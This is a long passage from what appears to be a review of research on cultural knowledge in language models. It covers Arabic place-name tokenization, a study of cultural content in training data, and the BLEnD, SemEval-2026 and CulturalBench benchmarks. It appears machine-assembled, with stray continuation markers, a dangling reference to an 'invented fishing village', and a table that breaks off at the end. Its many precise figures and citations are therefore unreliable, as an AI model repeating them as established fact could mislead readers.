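Models were least accurate on place names that formed a single token, particularly when the names were also ordinary words. When the tokenizer split a name into several pieces, accuracy improved and the difference between ambiguous and unambiguous names shrank. Models with a medium number of Arabic tokens in their vocabularies did better on single-token names than models with very many. ARBERT, an Arabic-only model with about 93,000 Arabic tokens, was one of the worst affected.

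This seems to conflict with the survey by Badhe and colleagues, which lists the splitting of rare names as a reason models fail to learn them. Both could be true, since a name split into several tokens may be harder to learn about but easier to tell apart from an ordinary word. But single-token names are also the most common words, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of tokenization from that of ambiguity. The models also differed in size, design and training data. A clean test would train the same model several times on the same text, changing only the tokenizer.

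### Extracting a name is not knowing about it

CAMeL-2 shows that a name can have a high word count because the word also has other meanings. Frequency may still matter for cultural knowledge, which the paper's main task does not require. A model could extract "makloube" from a recipe without being able to say what is in the dish, or miss the word in an Arabic post and still describe the dish correctly when asked.

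The result therefore resembles a language gap, but the model has misread a word and may still be able to recall the relevant facts. This error is also not favouritism in the usual sense. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) points out that Naous and Xu never concretely define "cultural bias". Here the term covers both cultural misjudgements, such as putting beer in a text about prayer, and misread words, such as taking makloube to mean "flipped".

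The pattern does not hold consistently in other languages either. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the original benchmark to nine Asian languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Urdu. The four models tested, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, preferred the Western name in roughly 30–40% of pairs even when only the Asian one fitted. In the extraction test, though, they often did better with local names than with Western ones. In Japanese, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was almost 19 points more accurate with local names than with Western ones, while in Vietnamese, Llama was almost 14 points less accurate with local names.

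Naous and colleagues excluded clothing from Camellia because people in China and Japan now wear traditional dress mostly on special occasions, which made everyday posts about it hard to find. So a type of artifact that people seldom discuss online is missing from the benchmark as well as scarce in the training text.

### Separating language skill from cultural knowledge

To find out whether models know more about a culture in its own language, researchers have to ask factual questions and control for the model's general skill in that language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues did this for 13 languages and 79 models in *The Masked Advantage* (June 2026).

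The researchers used two kinds of multiple-choice question. General questions, which required no local knowledge, measured how well a model worked in each language. Cultural questions came mostly from regional exams and benchmarks and covered subjects such as local history, law and customs. The Arabic set had 999 cultural questions. The researchers asked every question in both English and the local language, and native speakers checked the translations.

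Raw percentages from the two sets are hard to compare, because one set may simply be harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a statistical model from educational testing that estimates the difficulty *b* of each question and the ability *θ* of each language model on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

They estimated a separate ability for each kind of question in each language and calculated three differences:

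- **GlobalGap** = ability on general questions in the local language − ability on them in English
- **LocalGap** = ability on cultural questions in the local language − ability on them in English
- **KnowledgeGap** = LocalGap − GlobalGap

A positive KnowledgeGap means the local language helps with cultural questions more than the model's general skill in that language would predict. The general questions are a control, like a question about the Eiffel Tower asked in Twi.

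On average, models from outside the United Arab Emirates did slightly worse on cultural questions in Arabic than in English, but the drop was much smaller than on general questions. Their average LocalGap in Arabic was −0.12 and their KnowledgeGap was +0.65, which implies a GlobalGap of −0.77. With this LocalGap, a model that answers 60% of the cultural questions correctly in English would score about 57% in Arabic. If it lost as much ability in Arabic as it does on general questions, it would score about 41%.

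This pattern was typical of the main results, where GlobalGap was negative for every model in every language and KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations. LocalGap was mixed. On average it favoured Chinese and French over English, but not most of the other languages. A model's weaker command of a local language can therefore hide that language's advantage in the raw scores.

The amount of data available in a language correlated strongly with general skill (0.84 with GlobalGap) but not clearly with KnowledgeGap (−0.30). The model's origin seemed to matter more. Two models from the Emirates had a LocalGap of +0.82 in Arabic, so they answered Arab cultural questions better in Arabic than in English. Recent commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also did better in the local language in most cases, because they lost less ability when switching from English.

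### How large is the hidden advantage?

The study's design may exaggerate the advantage. The general questions were first written in English, and the cultural ones in the local language. If translation makes questions slightly harder, it lowers the local-language score on the first set and the English score on the second. Both effects increase KnowledgeGap. The same would happen if models had seen some of the original questions during training but not the translations. Checks by native speakers reduce the first problem but not the second. A fairer test would include general questions first written in Arabic and cultural questions that local people wrote in English.

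Other research is less favourable to asking in local languages. In *Do You Know About My Nation?*, Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) asked eight models about the monuments, national parks, wars and leaders of nine countries, in seven languages. The models usually did best in English or another Western language, even on questions about India, China or Japan. The study reports raw accuracy, so it does not separate knowledge from language skill. Its questions were also developed from lists on English Wikipedia, which favours facts well documented in English. Results for everyday customs may differ. In some studies, including the BLEnD benchmark, asking in the local language sometimes helped.

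These factual tests don't cover requests for advice or recommendations. Jain and Chopra (2026) found in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* that the language of an open-ended question changes the cultural context a model draws on, and that answers are worse overall in languages with little training data.

The evidence for Arabic comes from *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026), which examines answers to 1,623 questions on sensitive subjects such as religion and family life. Native speakers rated six models for cultural appropriateness. Google's Gemini 3.1 and the Arabic-focused Fanar 2.0 scored almost the same, at 3.84 and 3.83 out of 5. Raters marked Gemini down mainly for treating settled norms as open questions, and Fanar for errors such as misquoted scripture.

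For further comparisons, Altinisik and colleagues used an automated scorer trained on the human ratings. Asking in English lowered the score of every model but one. One sentence telling Gemini to answer from Arab cultural norms raised its score to 4.57, higher than that of any Arabic-focused model. The study covers norms rather than dishes or names, but the improvement resembles a default gap, since Gemini could give a more suitable answer but usually did not until asked.

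## From web text to chatbot: how much cultural material survives each training stage

Altinisik and colleagues improved Gemini's answers about Arab norms with a single sentence, which suggests that the model already had much of the knowledge it needed. Whether a chatbot uses such knowledge unprompted may depend on post-training. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere's research arm, Cohere Labs, examines how much cultural material the data for each training stage contains. The researchers found far less in post-training data than in web text. They argue that people who try to draw cultural knowledge out of a finished model too readily assume it is there.

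### Tagging 5.6 million examples

The researchers sampled ten datasets and had Cohere's Command A model tag each example. The tags recorded whether the example involved culture, which country or region it depended on, its subject (or "domain") and its task, such as translation or giving advice. A separate program identified each example's language.

The cultural tags covered facts and traditions, shared values, behaviour in social situations, and stereotypes, with a general category for looser references. Adding up the cost of a wedding in rupees counted as cultural, but "Tell me about Mount Everest" did not. Translating a book passage from Russian to Korean also counted, so about 95% of translation requests have a cultural tag. These requests make up more than a quarter of the cultural prompts in the main post-training datasets and a collection of user conversations, although many may have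 nothing to do with local customs.

To check the tags, three native speakers tagged each prompt in a sample covering six languages. The study reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For place, agreement between Command A and the annotators' majority tag ranged from 0.49 in Korean to 1.00 in Hindi. For culture, it ranged from 0.11 in Traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi, and was 0.27 in English. The annotators did not agree much better with one another (0.24 to 0.57), so the culture category itself is unclear.

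These figures measure agreement on which of seven culture tags to choose, and agreement might be higher on the simpler question of whether a prompt is cultural at all. The test prompts all came from the Aya Dataset, which a multilingual community of volunteers wrote, so the check did not cover web pages or most technical data. The tags are probably good enough to show a large difference between datasets, but not one of a few percentage points.

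### Cultural content in each dataset

The table shows the results for the four main training datasets. The last column combines the examples that Command A classified as mathematics or code.

| Dataset | Use in training | Cultural | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Web text for pretraining | 65.0% | 0.1% |
| Dolci Instruct | Sample instructions and answers | 12.1% | 50% |
| UltraFeedback | Rated answers, for teaching preferences | 17.9% | 9% |
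| OpenThoughts | Worked reasoning problems | 0.8% | 93% |

UltraFeedback has a higher percentage of cultural prompts than Dolci, so the percentage does not fall at every step. Sahu and colleagues write that UltraFeedback contains less cultural data, which is true by count (about 11,000 prompts against 182,000) but not by percentage. Dolci's percentage is lower mainly because half of the dataset is mathematics and code. Among humanities and arts prompts, 49% are cultural in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback.

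The mix of subjects explains only part of the 53-point drop in cultural share from CulturaX's web text to Dolci's prompts. If Dolci had CulturaX's mix of subjects but kept its own cultural share within each subject, about 26% of its prompts would be cultural. If it had CulturaX's cultural shares but kept its own mix of subjects, the figure would be about 35%. The mix of subjects therefore accounts for between a quarter and just over half of the drop, and lower cultural shares within subjects account for the rest. In the general category, which includes recipes, lifestyle blogs and social media, the cultural share falls from 74% to 28%.

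Some of that fall may come from the method. Command A processed whole web documents, up to 5,000 tokens long, but only the prompts in the post-training data. A long page is more likely to mention a festival or a local currency than a one-line request is.

The researchers tagged prompts but not answers, which also limits what we can learn from the study about default gaps. They assume that a good answer to a cultural prompt will be cultural too, and call their figures an optimistic estimate. But a prompt such as "What should I cook tonight?" would probably get no cultural tag, even though the sample answer helps teach the model whether to suggest pasta or banku.

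The four datasets also weren't all used to train the same model. Ai2 made Dolci for Olmo 3, which it pretrained on its own corpus rather than CulturaX. Other developers may use quite different mixtures, and most do not publish them. Post-training data can also contain much more cultural content than Dolci does. In the Aya Dataset, which also consists of instructions, 68% of the prompts are cultural. In ShareLM, a collection of real conversations between people and AI models, 24% of users' requests are cultural, about twice the share in Dolci.

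### Which places the cultural examples describe

A few countries account for a large share of the cultural examples that Command A could link to a place. India has the largest share in both CulturaX and Dolci. CulturaX's top 50 places include only one country each from Africa, South America and North America.

This ranking does not reflect the web's natural mix, because the researchers sampled 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language. Amharic therefore has as many as Spanish. India probably ranked first partly because it has many languages with their own web text, each of which could add up to 10,000 documents. About twenty countries share the 10,000 Spanish documents, so Argentina and Colombia had little chance of a high rank. These language quotas cannot explain India's lead in Dolci, which the researchers sampled uniformly.

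The shares within each language do not have this problem. The table gives the leading places among the located cultural examples in CulturaX.

| Language | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Spain 31.5% | Mexico 13.5% | Argentina 12.5% |
| Arabic | Egypt 18.7% | Saudi Arabia 10.8% | Morocco 5.7% |
| English | United States 18.1% | India 8.3% | United Kingdom 4.5% |
| Portuguese | Brazil 74.1% | Portugal 10.7% | United States 1.3% |
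| Amharic | Ethiopia 73.4% | Turkey 2.9% | Eritrea 2.4% |

Spain has more than twice Mexico's share of the Spanish examples, although Mexico has well over twice as many people. A model could learn a lot about food from Spanish text and still know little about Honduras. Egypt ranks first among Arab countries, but its 18.7% is low for its population, since roughly a quarter of the people in those countries live there. Saudi Arabia's 10.8% is high for its population.

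Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it covered but barely raised the overall share of cultural material. Translating existing text into another language does not add places, however. For example, a mathematics problem about apples describes no new place when it is translated into Thai.

### Two attempts to add culture during training

The researchers then tested whether their tags could improve a small model with 3.35 billion parameters. They translated about 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 languages, which produced 3.1 million examples.

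The first experiment started with Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model that had already gone through post-training, and trained it further on the 15% of examples with a cultural tag. Its score rose 0.2 points to 71.0% on NormAd, which tests whether a model can judge if behaviour in a short story is socially acceptable in a given country. On BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge across countries, its score fell 0.8 points to 32.0%, and its mathematics score fell 5 points.

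The training data may explain this poor result. The 474,800 cultural examples are mostly translations of about 7,000 English prompts. Translating a question about Thanksgiving into Swahili gives a model more practice in Swahili but no new facts about Kenya. Sahu and colleagues note that earlier studies had more success with data that people had chosen for its cultural content.

The second experiment used all 3.1 million examples and started from the base model, before post-training. The researchers trained one version on the plain examples. For the other, they added the tags for culture, place, subject, task and language to the prompts and to the start of the answers. They randomly removed many of the tags from the prompts so that the model would learn to work without them.

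The version with tags scored 73.4% on the norms test, 8 points more than the version without. It also gained 6 points on a test of social stereotypes and 2.3 on general knowledge, but fell from 30% to 29% on everyday knowledge. Cohere Labs' *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a blog post about the study, lists the three gains but not this loss.

The 8-point gain also depends on how the researchers ran the test. They tried the norms questions in English and in several languages, with and without asking the model to reason step by step:

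| Norms test | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| Several languages, immediate answer | 65.4% | 73.4% |
| Several languages, step-by-step reasoning | 68.6% | 64.7% |
| English, immediate answer | 72.6% | 75.4% |
| English, step-by-step reasoning | 70.6% | 66.9% |

The tags helped only when the model answered immediately, and the average gain across the four versions was less than 1 point. Perhaps writing the tags works like a short reasoning step, because the model has to identify the country and the kind of question before it answers. Each result comes from a single training run, so the 1-point loss on everyday knowledge and some of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

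### Do the experiments support the claim?

The version of the model with tags probably gave better answers because it made better use of knowledge that both versions had. Both learned from the same examples, and the tags added labels but hardly any facts about local customs. The gain from tags is therefore not evidence for the claim in the study's subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data".

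Another result in the study's appendix supports this reading. A model trained on the English prompts alone, without tags, answered 48% of the English norms questions correctly when it replied immediately and 69% when it reasoned first, without any retraining.

The everyday-knowledge results fit the subtitle better. Neither experiment added much new information about local life or raised the score. It may still have been possible to draw out the missing answers, but the researchers did not check whether the models could recognise the same facts or complete statements of them.

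The data shares cannot answer the question either, because they measure what later training data contains, not what a model forgets while learning from it. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much cultural knowledge from pretraining is lost in later stages.

### Forgotten or just not mentioned?

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used simple facts about cities to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after the post-training that turned it into an assistant. It traced which parts of the model affected whether it classified a statement as true, and found almost the same pattern in both versions. The facts appear to stay in the same place, although some could still become weaker.

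Results from larger models are also evidence against widespread forgetting. The frontier models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts in the study, despite extensive post-training.

Some later stages may help models state what they know. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested saved versions of Olmo 3 7B and found that training on preferences increased the number of correct factual claims in its answers, though the model also refused to answer more often. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) compared the base and finished versions of four models. The probability of choosing the culturally related identity was 0.51–0.55 in the base versions, barely above chance, and 0.60–0.74 in the finished ones. The paper concludes that post-training strengthens cultural associations already present in the base models.

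The pattern is similar for norms. *The Culture Within* (2026) trained models on the documented norms of 67 countries and tested them on eight others. One training method worked as well for the new countries as for those used in training, so the models had learned a way to handle norms rather than facts about particular places. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sensitive survey questions about the Middle East and North Africa and found that safety training mostly suppressed their knowledge of local values instead of erasing it.

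Post-training seems to reduce variety, which could widen the default gap. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 7B by generating 16 answers to each prompt and measuring how much they differed in meaning, across 15 tasks including summaries, stories and contested opinions. The version trained on Dolci Instruct kept only 34% of the base model's variety, and a version trained for reasoning kept 38%. The effective number of different answers, measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

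The two versions lost their variety at different stages. The reasoning version lost 62% during training on sample answers, which came from two other models. The Dolci version, whose sample answers came from more sources, lost 38% at that stage and another 23% during preference training. This partly supports Sahu and colleagues' emphasis on training data. The finished models wrote better stories than the base model while varying them less, so the narrowing isn't simply a loss of ability. Karouzos and colleagues did not test whether suggestions for festivals narrow in the same way. If they do, a model could keep mentioning Diwali and Christmas and stop mentioning Homowo, even though it retains information about all three.

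Naming a culture in the prompt can help a model use some of the local knowledge it otherwise leaves unused. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models did much better on cultural tasks when the prompt named the culture than when they had to infer it from the language. But naming the culture also made open-ended answers more alike and more stereotyped. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han and Agrawal, 2025) studied training that makes a model process different languages more similarly. In all six languages, this training helped facts carry over from one language to another but made answers less local. Steering the trained models improved the balance between these two effects, which suggests that at least some of the local knowledge was still there.

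### When the knowledge really is missing

The best support for Sahu and colleagues' claim comes from *CARE*, in which Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected native speakers' ratings of answers to 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. They used these ratings to train four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored the models' new answers from 1 to 10.

Average scores mostly rose, but models that started with little knowledge of a subject often gained little. Mistral 7B's score for named Chinese things, such as dishes and festivals, fell from 3.03 to 2.43. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 2.20 to 3.20 on named Japanese things, but a version with further pretraining and instruction training on Japanese text scored 5.63 before any training on the ratings. On average across all the Japanese questions, the extra Japanese training raised scores by 1 to 3 points, and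 training on the ratings then added 0.1 to 0.4. This is consistent with a learning gap, where a model needs more text about a culture before better answering habits can help.

The same study gives a reason not to judge post-training data by its cultural share alone. Guo and colleagues also trained the four models on a translated selection from UltraFeedback, a general dataset. Sahu and colleagues found that only 18% of UltraFeedback's prompts were cultural, yet all four models scored higher on Arab culture after this training. On Chinese culture, two improved and two got worse.

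The remedy therefore depends on the kind of gap, as *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) also argues. Unused knowledge may need only better prompting or steering, while missing knowledge requires more data or training. Researchers could use Olmo 3 to tell the two apart, because Ai2 has published its training data and saved versions from every stage. They could search the data for banku, then ask each version what banku is and what to cook tonight. If only the base model can describe the dish, post-training has probably damaged the knowledge or made it harder to reach. If every version can describe it but the later ones suggest it less often, post-training has widened the default gap.

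## BLEnD and its successors: everyday questions across countries and languages

BLEnD, the test that Sahu and colleagues used, covers everyday knowledge, such as what schoolchildren eat at lunch or which holiday brings a family together. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) argue that people know these things well but rarely write them down, so benchmarks drawn from Wikipedia miss them. They therefore collected both questions and answers from native speakers.

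### Five hundred questions for sixteen places

BLEnD covers 13 countries and three regions: Assam in India, West Java in Indonesia, and Northern Nigeria. In each place, at least two people wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six subjects: food, sport, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure. The instructions ruled out yes-or-no questions and stereotypes, and discouraged factual questions.

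The team then removed duplicates and any question that applied to only one country. This left 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Native speakers translated them so that people in all 16 places answered the same questions, in 13 languages. The team would have removed a question about how people celebrate Bihu, Assam's main festival, because it makes no sense in Greece. Bihu could therefore appear only as an answer, and all five people from Assam named it as the holiday when families reunite.

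Five people from each place answered each question, giving up to three short answers without using search engines or AI. In eight places, the team recruited 40 to 119 people online and split the questions among them. In the other eight, the same five people answered every question. Ethiopia's five were all men under 40 with university degrees, and three of North Korea's five had spent less than half their lives there.

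### Scoring a question about street food

One question asks what street food people from Ethiopia like to eat. Four of the annotators named chips, and two named *qollo*, a snack of roasted grain.

In the short-answer test, software reduces words to their basic forms and looks for the annotators' answers in the model's response. The score for a place *c* is

*S*(*c*) = (100 / |*Q*|) Σ*q* *s*(*q*, *c*)

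Here |*Q*| is the number of questions, and *s*(*q*, *c*) is 1 if the response to question *q* contains any of the annotators' answers and 0 otherwise. "Chips" and "qollo" both score 1, regardless of how many annotators gave each answer. Sambusa, a fried pastry that vendors also sell on Ethiopian streets, scores 0 because none of the five annotators mentioned it. The researchers dropped questions that three or more annotators could not answer. They prompted the model with each question in two ways, once directly and once with an instruction to answer as a person from the country, and averaged the results.

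BLEnD rewards typical answers over emblematic ones. The most popular answer here is chips, the kind of food that Li and colleagues classed as generic. A model that favors distinctively Ethiopian foods could get the question wrong. Reviewers who examined a sample of wrong answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 judged 48% of the Ethiopian ones to be stereotypical. For West Java, GPT-4 frequently answered questions about food with *seblak*, one of the region's best-known dishes, whatever the question was.

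The multiple-choice test is only in English, and the correct option is the answer with the most votes. Each of the three wrong options is an answer that at least two people gave in another place. For Ethiopia, the options could be chips, couscous (from Algeria), doner kebab (from Azerbaijan) and tofu rice (from North Korea). A model could pick chips by linking the other three to where they came from, even if it had learned nothing about Ethiopia.

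Software generated many versions of each question by combining different wrong options. Six possible wrong options, for example, give 20 sets of three. The benchmark's 37,557 multiple-choice questions therefore cover far fewer separate facts. Holidays and leisure account for 2,135 of Iran's 3,699 questions and family life for 50, so a few templates about holidays may determine much of Iran's score.

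### The scores in 2024

GPT-4 did best overall of the models that Myung and colleagues tested. The table shows its scores for 11 of the 16 places.

| Place and local language | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (English) | 83.2 | 83.2 | 93.3 |
| South Korea (Korean) | 81.0 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Spain (Spanish) | 79.0 | 67.9 | 92.0 |
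| Mexico (Spanish) | 77.5 | 63.2 | 88.0 |
| Iran (Persian) | 73.0 | 65.5 | 86.5 |
| Azerbaijan (Azerbaijani) | 62.1 | 64.6 | 86.6 |
| West Java (Sundanese) | 55.8 | 55.7 | 87.9 |
| North Korea (Korean) | 49.3 | 46.6 | 78.6 |
| Assam (Assamese) | 49.1 | 54.1 | 71.8 |
| Northern Nigeria (Hausa) | 45.9 | 37.7 | 76.4 |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 25.9 | 46.0 | 66.5 |

The largest gap in scores was 57 points, between questions about the United States and questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic. When the questions about Ethiopia were asked in English, the gap was 37 points, so about a third of the 57 points came from the language of the question. In English, scores were lowest on questions about Northern Nigeria, at 45 points below the United States.

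Averaged across all the models, asking questions in the local language rather than English raised scores for well-resourced languages, such as Spanish and Chinese, and lowered them for languages with little text, such as Azerbaijani and Amharic. The strongest models did not follow this pattern closely. GPT-4 scored 8 points higher in Hausa than in English. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did better in the local language in 13 of the 14 places where the researchers tested both languages, including Azerbaijan, West Java and Assam. The only exception was Ethiopia, where the local language tested was Amharic.

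Scoring may explain some of this. The annotators' answers in Hausa include *awara*, which appears in the English version as "fried bean cake". A model that answered the English question with "awara" would get no credit unless the list of accepted variants included the Hausa name.

With questions in Korean, GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, so language does not fully explain the differences between countries. When reviewers attributed a wrong answer about North Korea to another country's perspective, that country was usually South Korea. By contrast, the gap between Spain and Mexico with questions in Spanish was less than 2 points.

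Models also did worse on food and holidays than on work and education. Myung and colleagues suggest that these topics are harder because they are more subjective.

### SemEval-2026: a competition on new places

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language technology. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 datasets, each pairing a language with a place. The additions include Morocco, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Sri Lanka, the Philippines, Japan, Ireland, Sweden and Ecuador, as well as Singapore in four languages.

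Track A used short answers, in either English or the local language, and Track B used multiple choice in English. Teams could enter any kind of system but could not train it on the benchmark. More than 140 participants registered, 62 teams made final submissions, and 19 submitted papers describing their systems.

For comparison, the organisers also tested two ordinary models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with simple prompts. The table gives average scores on the new datasets.

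| System | Method | Track A | Track B |
|---|---|---|---|
| king001 | Finds text about the region and gives it to GPT-5.2-chat | 59.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Simple prompt | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| K-NLPers | Several models answer, debate and settle on one answer | 55.1 | 90.6 |
| GUIR | In Track B, GPT-5-mini reasons step by step, then voting and a three-way debate correct its errors | 54.4 | 94.8 |
| Pinetree | Qwen and DeepSeek models, with prompts that favour common habits over stereotypes | – | 93.1 |
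| Qwen3 | Simple prompt | 52.0 | 89.6 |
| LocuPrompt | Chooses the best model for each place, answers in English and translates | 48.3 | 78.8 |

Another team, uir-cis-7, came second in Track B. It told a model to take on the persona of someone from the place and reason about each option before choosing.

The winner of Track A used a newer model and retrieval, but its average was no higher than GPT-4.1's with a simple prompt. Some of the remaining errors may come from the scoring. GUIR had people check its Persian answers for Iran, and they rated the system 18 percentage points higher than the software had. The software had missed some correct answers because Persian words take many forms. Ousidhoum and colleagues chose not to accept answers just for being similar in meaning, because similar answers, such as "croissant" and "cake" for breakfast, can refer to different foods. This avoids giving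 credit for near misses but makes the test sensitive to wording.

### The lowest scores

Morocco and Sri Lanka had the lowest Track A scores in their local languages, for both the winning system and GPT-4.1. The table compares them with three other countries.

| Country and local language | king001, local | GPT-4.1, local | king001, English | GPT-4.1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco (Arabic) | 32.0 | 31.2 | 47.8 | 43.4 |
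| Sri Lanka (Tamil) | 36.0 | 38.6 | 52.2 | 47.4 |
| Ireland (Irish) | 48.8 | 41.0 | 59.4 | 60.0 |
| Japan (Japanese) | 68.2 | 66.4 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| France (French) | 72.6 | 78.6 | 64.0 | 67.4 |

Dialect may have lowered Morocco's score in Arabic. If annotators wrote in everyday Moroccan Arabic and the models replied in Standard Arabic, exact matching would reject some correct answers. Dialect cannot be the whole explanation, since Morocco also had the lowest score in English.

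The results for Singapore help separate the effect of language from the effect of place. On questions about Singapore, GPT-4.1 scored 85.2 in English, 80.8 in Mandarin, 76.6 in Malay and 65.2 in Tamil, so changing the language changed the score by up to 20 points. But in Tamil, the model scored 27 points higher on questions about Singapore than on questions about Sri Lanka, so weak Tamil alone cannot explain the Sri Lankan score.

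On questions asked in English, GPT-4.1 scored 54.0 for Japan and 61.2 for both Ecuador and the Philippines. The web has far more material about Japan than about either other country, so web popularity alone cannot explain the ranking.

In Track B, GPT-4.1 scored 84.9 on Morocco and GUIR scored 91.5. The models may have recognised many Moroccan answers that they could not produce, or they may have ruled out the answers from other countries.

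### Translated questions and local life

For the newly added places, the organisers reused existing questions instead of having local people write new ones. They had most of the original questions translated from English, and adapted existing versions for Australia, Ecuador and the three new Arabic datasets. For example, a question about the most common snack for American schoolchildren became one about Australian schoolchildren. Annotators could mark a question as inapplicable if it made no sense locally, such as one about the Mid-Autumn Festival in Bulgaria.

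Anything local therefore has to come from the answers. People in Morocco could say what they eat at a celebration, but they could not add a question about a custom nobody in the original 16 places had thought to ask about. Even a question that made sense everywhere could miss what local people care about most.

One advantage of the format over Wikidata is that annotators need no published source. If someone from the invented fishing village took part, they could name smoked-crab porridge as a food for special occasions, and it would become an accepted answer. But a model would get the same credit for naming a famous dish that another annotator had listed, so the short-answer test can include an undocumented dish without testing whether a model knows about it.

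### CulturalBench: different questions for each place

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) has 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, all in English. Contributors described customs they had observed, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with packets of tissues. An AI assistant turned each description into a multiple-choice question. The contributor then tested the question on a model and could revise it to make it harder.

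The researchers later sorted the questions into 17 topics, including food, greetings and the workplace, which they had not chosen in advance. Five people from the relevant place checked each question, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least four agreed on an answer. Chiu and colleagues criticise BLEnD for not having people check its final questions, though the SemEval organisers later had annotators review the multiple-choice ones.

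Because the questions differ from place to place, regional scores are harder to compare than in BLEnD. For example, 39% of the Italian questions were about food, while the largest topic in the Israeli questions was religion, at 24%. Each place also has only about 38 questions, too few for a precise score for any one country.

The agreement rule can also exclude customs that only part of a country shares. People in England, for instance, could not answer questions about Welsh customs, so the team sent those questions to people living in Wales. The team could do this only for the United Kingdom and the United States. Elsewhere, a question about a dish from one province could fail because the people checking it came from another.

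The easy version uses ordinary multiple choice. The hard version presents the four options separately, and the model must correctly label every one as true or false. In Chiu and colleagues' 2025 edition, OpenAI's o1 scored highest on the hard version, with 61.5%, compared with 89.6% on the easy one. People scored 92.4%, although the agreement rule made a high human score likely.

Much of o1's drop could come from the stricter scoring. A model that judged each option correctly 89% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right about 63% of the time (0.89⁴ ≈ 0.63). But the easy version was also open to guessing. A program that ignored the question and chose the option most closely associated with the country's name scored 40.4%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

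Questions with several correct answers were especially hard for models. One asks which utensils Chinese people usually use. Both chopsticks and spoons can be correct, but a model that knows the emblematic answer may wrongly reject a more ordinary one, such as spoons. The models' average accuracy on the hard version was 49.6% for questions with one correct answer and 20.9% for those with more. The gap for people was only 6 points.

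Average scores by region ranged from 57.9% for North America to 37.8% for the Middle East. South Asia scored 51.5%, while South America and Eastern Europe both scored 41.5%. Models had no clear advantage on questions about their own region. GPT-4o scored 64.6% on East Asia, ahead of China's DeepSeek V3 (61.3%) and Qwen 2.5 (58.8%). In BLEnD, however, Alibaba's models slightly outscored GPT-4 on questions about China asked in Chinese. CulturalBench may hide this kind of advantage because its questions are in English.

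### Has the gap between countries narrowed?

The 2024 and 2026 papers report results for GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 on the original BLEnD questions. The table shows how many points lower the models scored for each place than for the United States.

| Place and test | GPT-4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, short answers in Amharic | 57 | 45 |
| Ethiopia, short answers in English | 37 | 38 |
| Northern Nigeria, short answers in Hausa | 37 | 48 |
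| Ethiopia, multiple choice | 27 | 18 |
| Azerbaijan, multiple choice | 7 | 15 |

The gap between countries has not narrowed consistently. Ethiopia caught up somewhat in Amharic and in multiple choice but not in English short answers, while Northern Nigeria and Azerbaijan fell further behind. Average multiple-choice accuracy rose from about 85% to 88%. A country that already scores 95% has little room to improve, so others can catch up even if the model learns little about them.

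The short-answer comparison is rough because the scoring seems to have changed. Even GPT-4.1's score for the United States was 3 points lower than GPT-4's. The later scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that the organisers counted all 500 questions, including those that most annotators could not answer.

Very high scores on the original questions are not reliable evidence of progress either, because the answers have been public since 2024. king001 scored between 93.6 and 100 on every original dataset, including 97.8 in Amharic, where GPT-4.1 scored 35.4. Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that newer models, including GPT-5, were trained on BLEnD. The winning system's retrieval step could also have found the published answers. The organisers therefore based their main results on the new datasets.

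The teams used models that the leading companies have since replaced, so the competition does not show how large the gaps are today. Two other recent benchmarks, Global PIQA and OpenAI's IndQA, avoid translating one set of questions into every language. Global PIQA tests practical common sense in more than 100 languages, and IndQA has expert-written questions about Indian culture in 12 languages. IndQA covers only India, so a rising score on it could not show whether the gap between countries had narrowed.

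### Testing whether models know which countries are similar

BLEnD uses other countries' answers as wrong options, but neighbouring countries often share dishes and customs. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether models capture these similarities. It covers 170 countries and nine subjects, including food, religion, holidays and currency.

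MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes the method in its article *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026). The researchers ask a model the same question about every country and record the probability it gives each possible answer. They then build a matrix of how similar the model's answers for different countries are and calculate two measures from it.

The first, effective rank, estimates how many distinct patterns the matrix contains, much as the Vendi score does for a collection of images. The second measure, the spectral gap ratio, is high when countries share a dominant pattern. Together, the measures give four categories:

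| | Countries have much in common | Countries have little in common |
|---|---|---|
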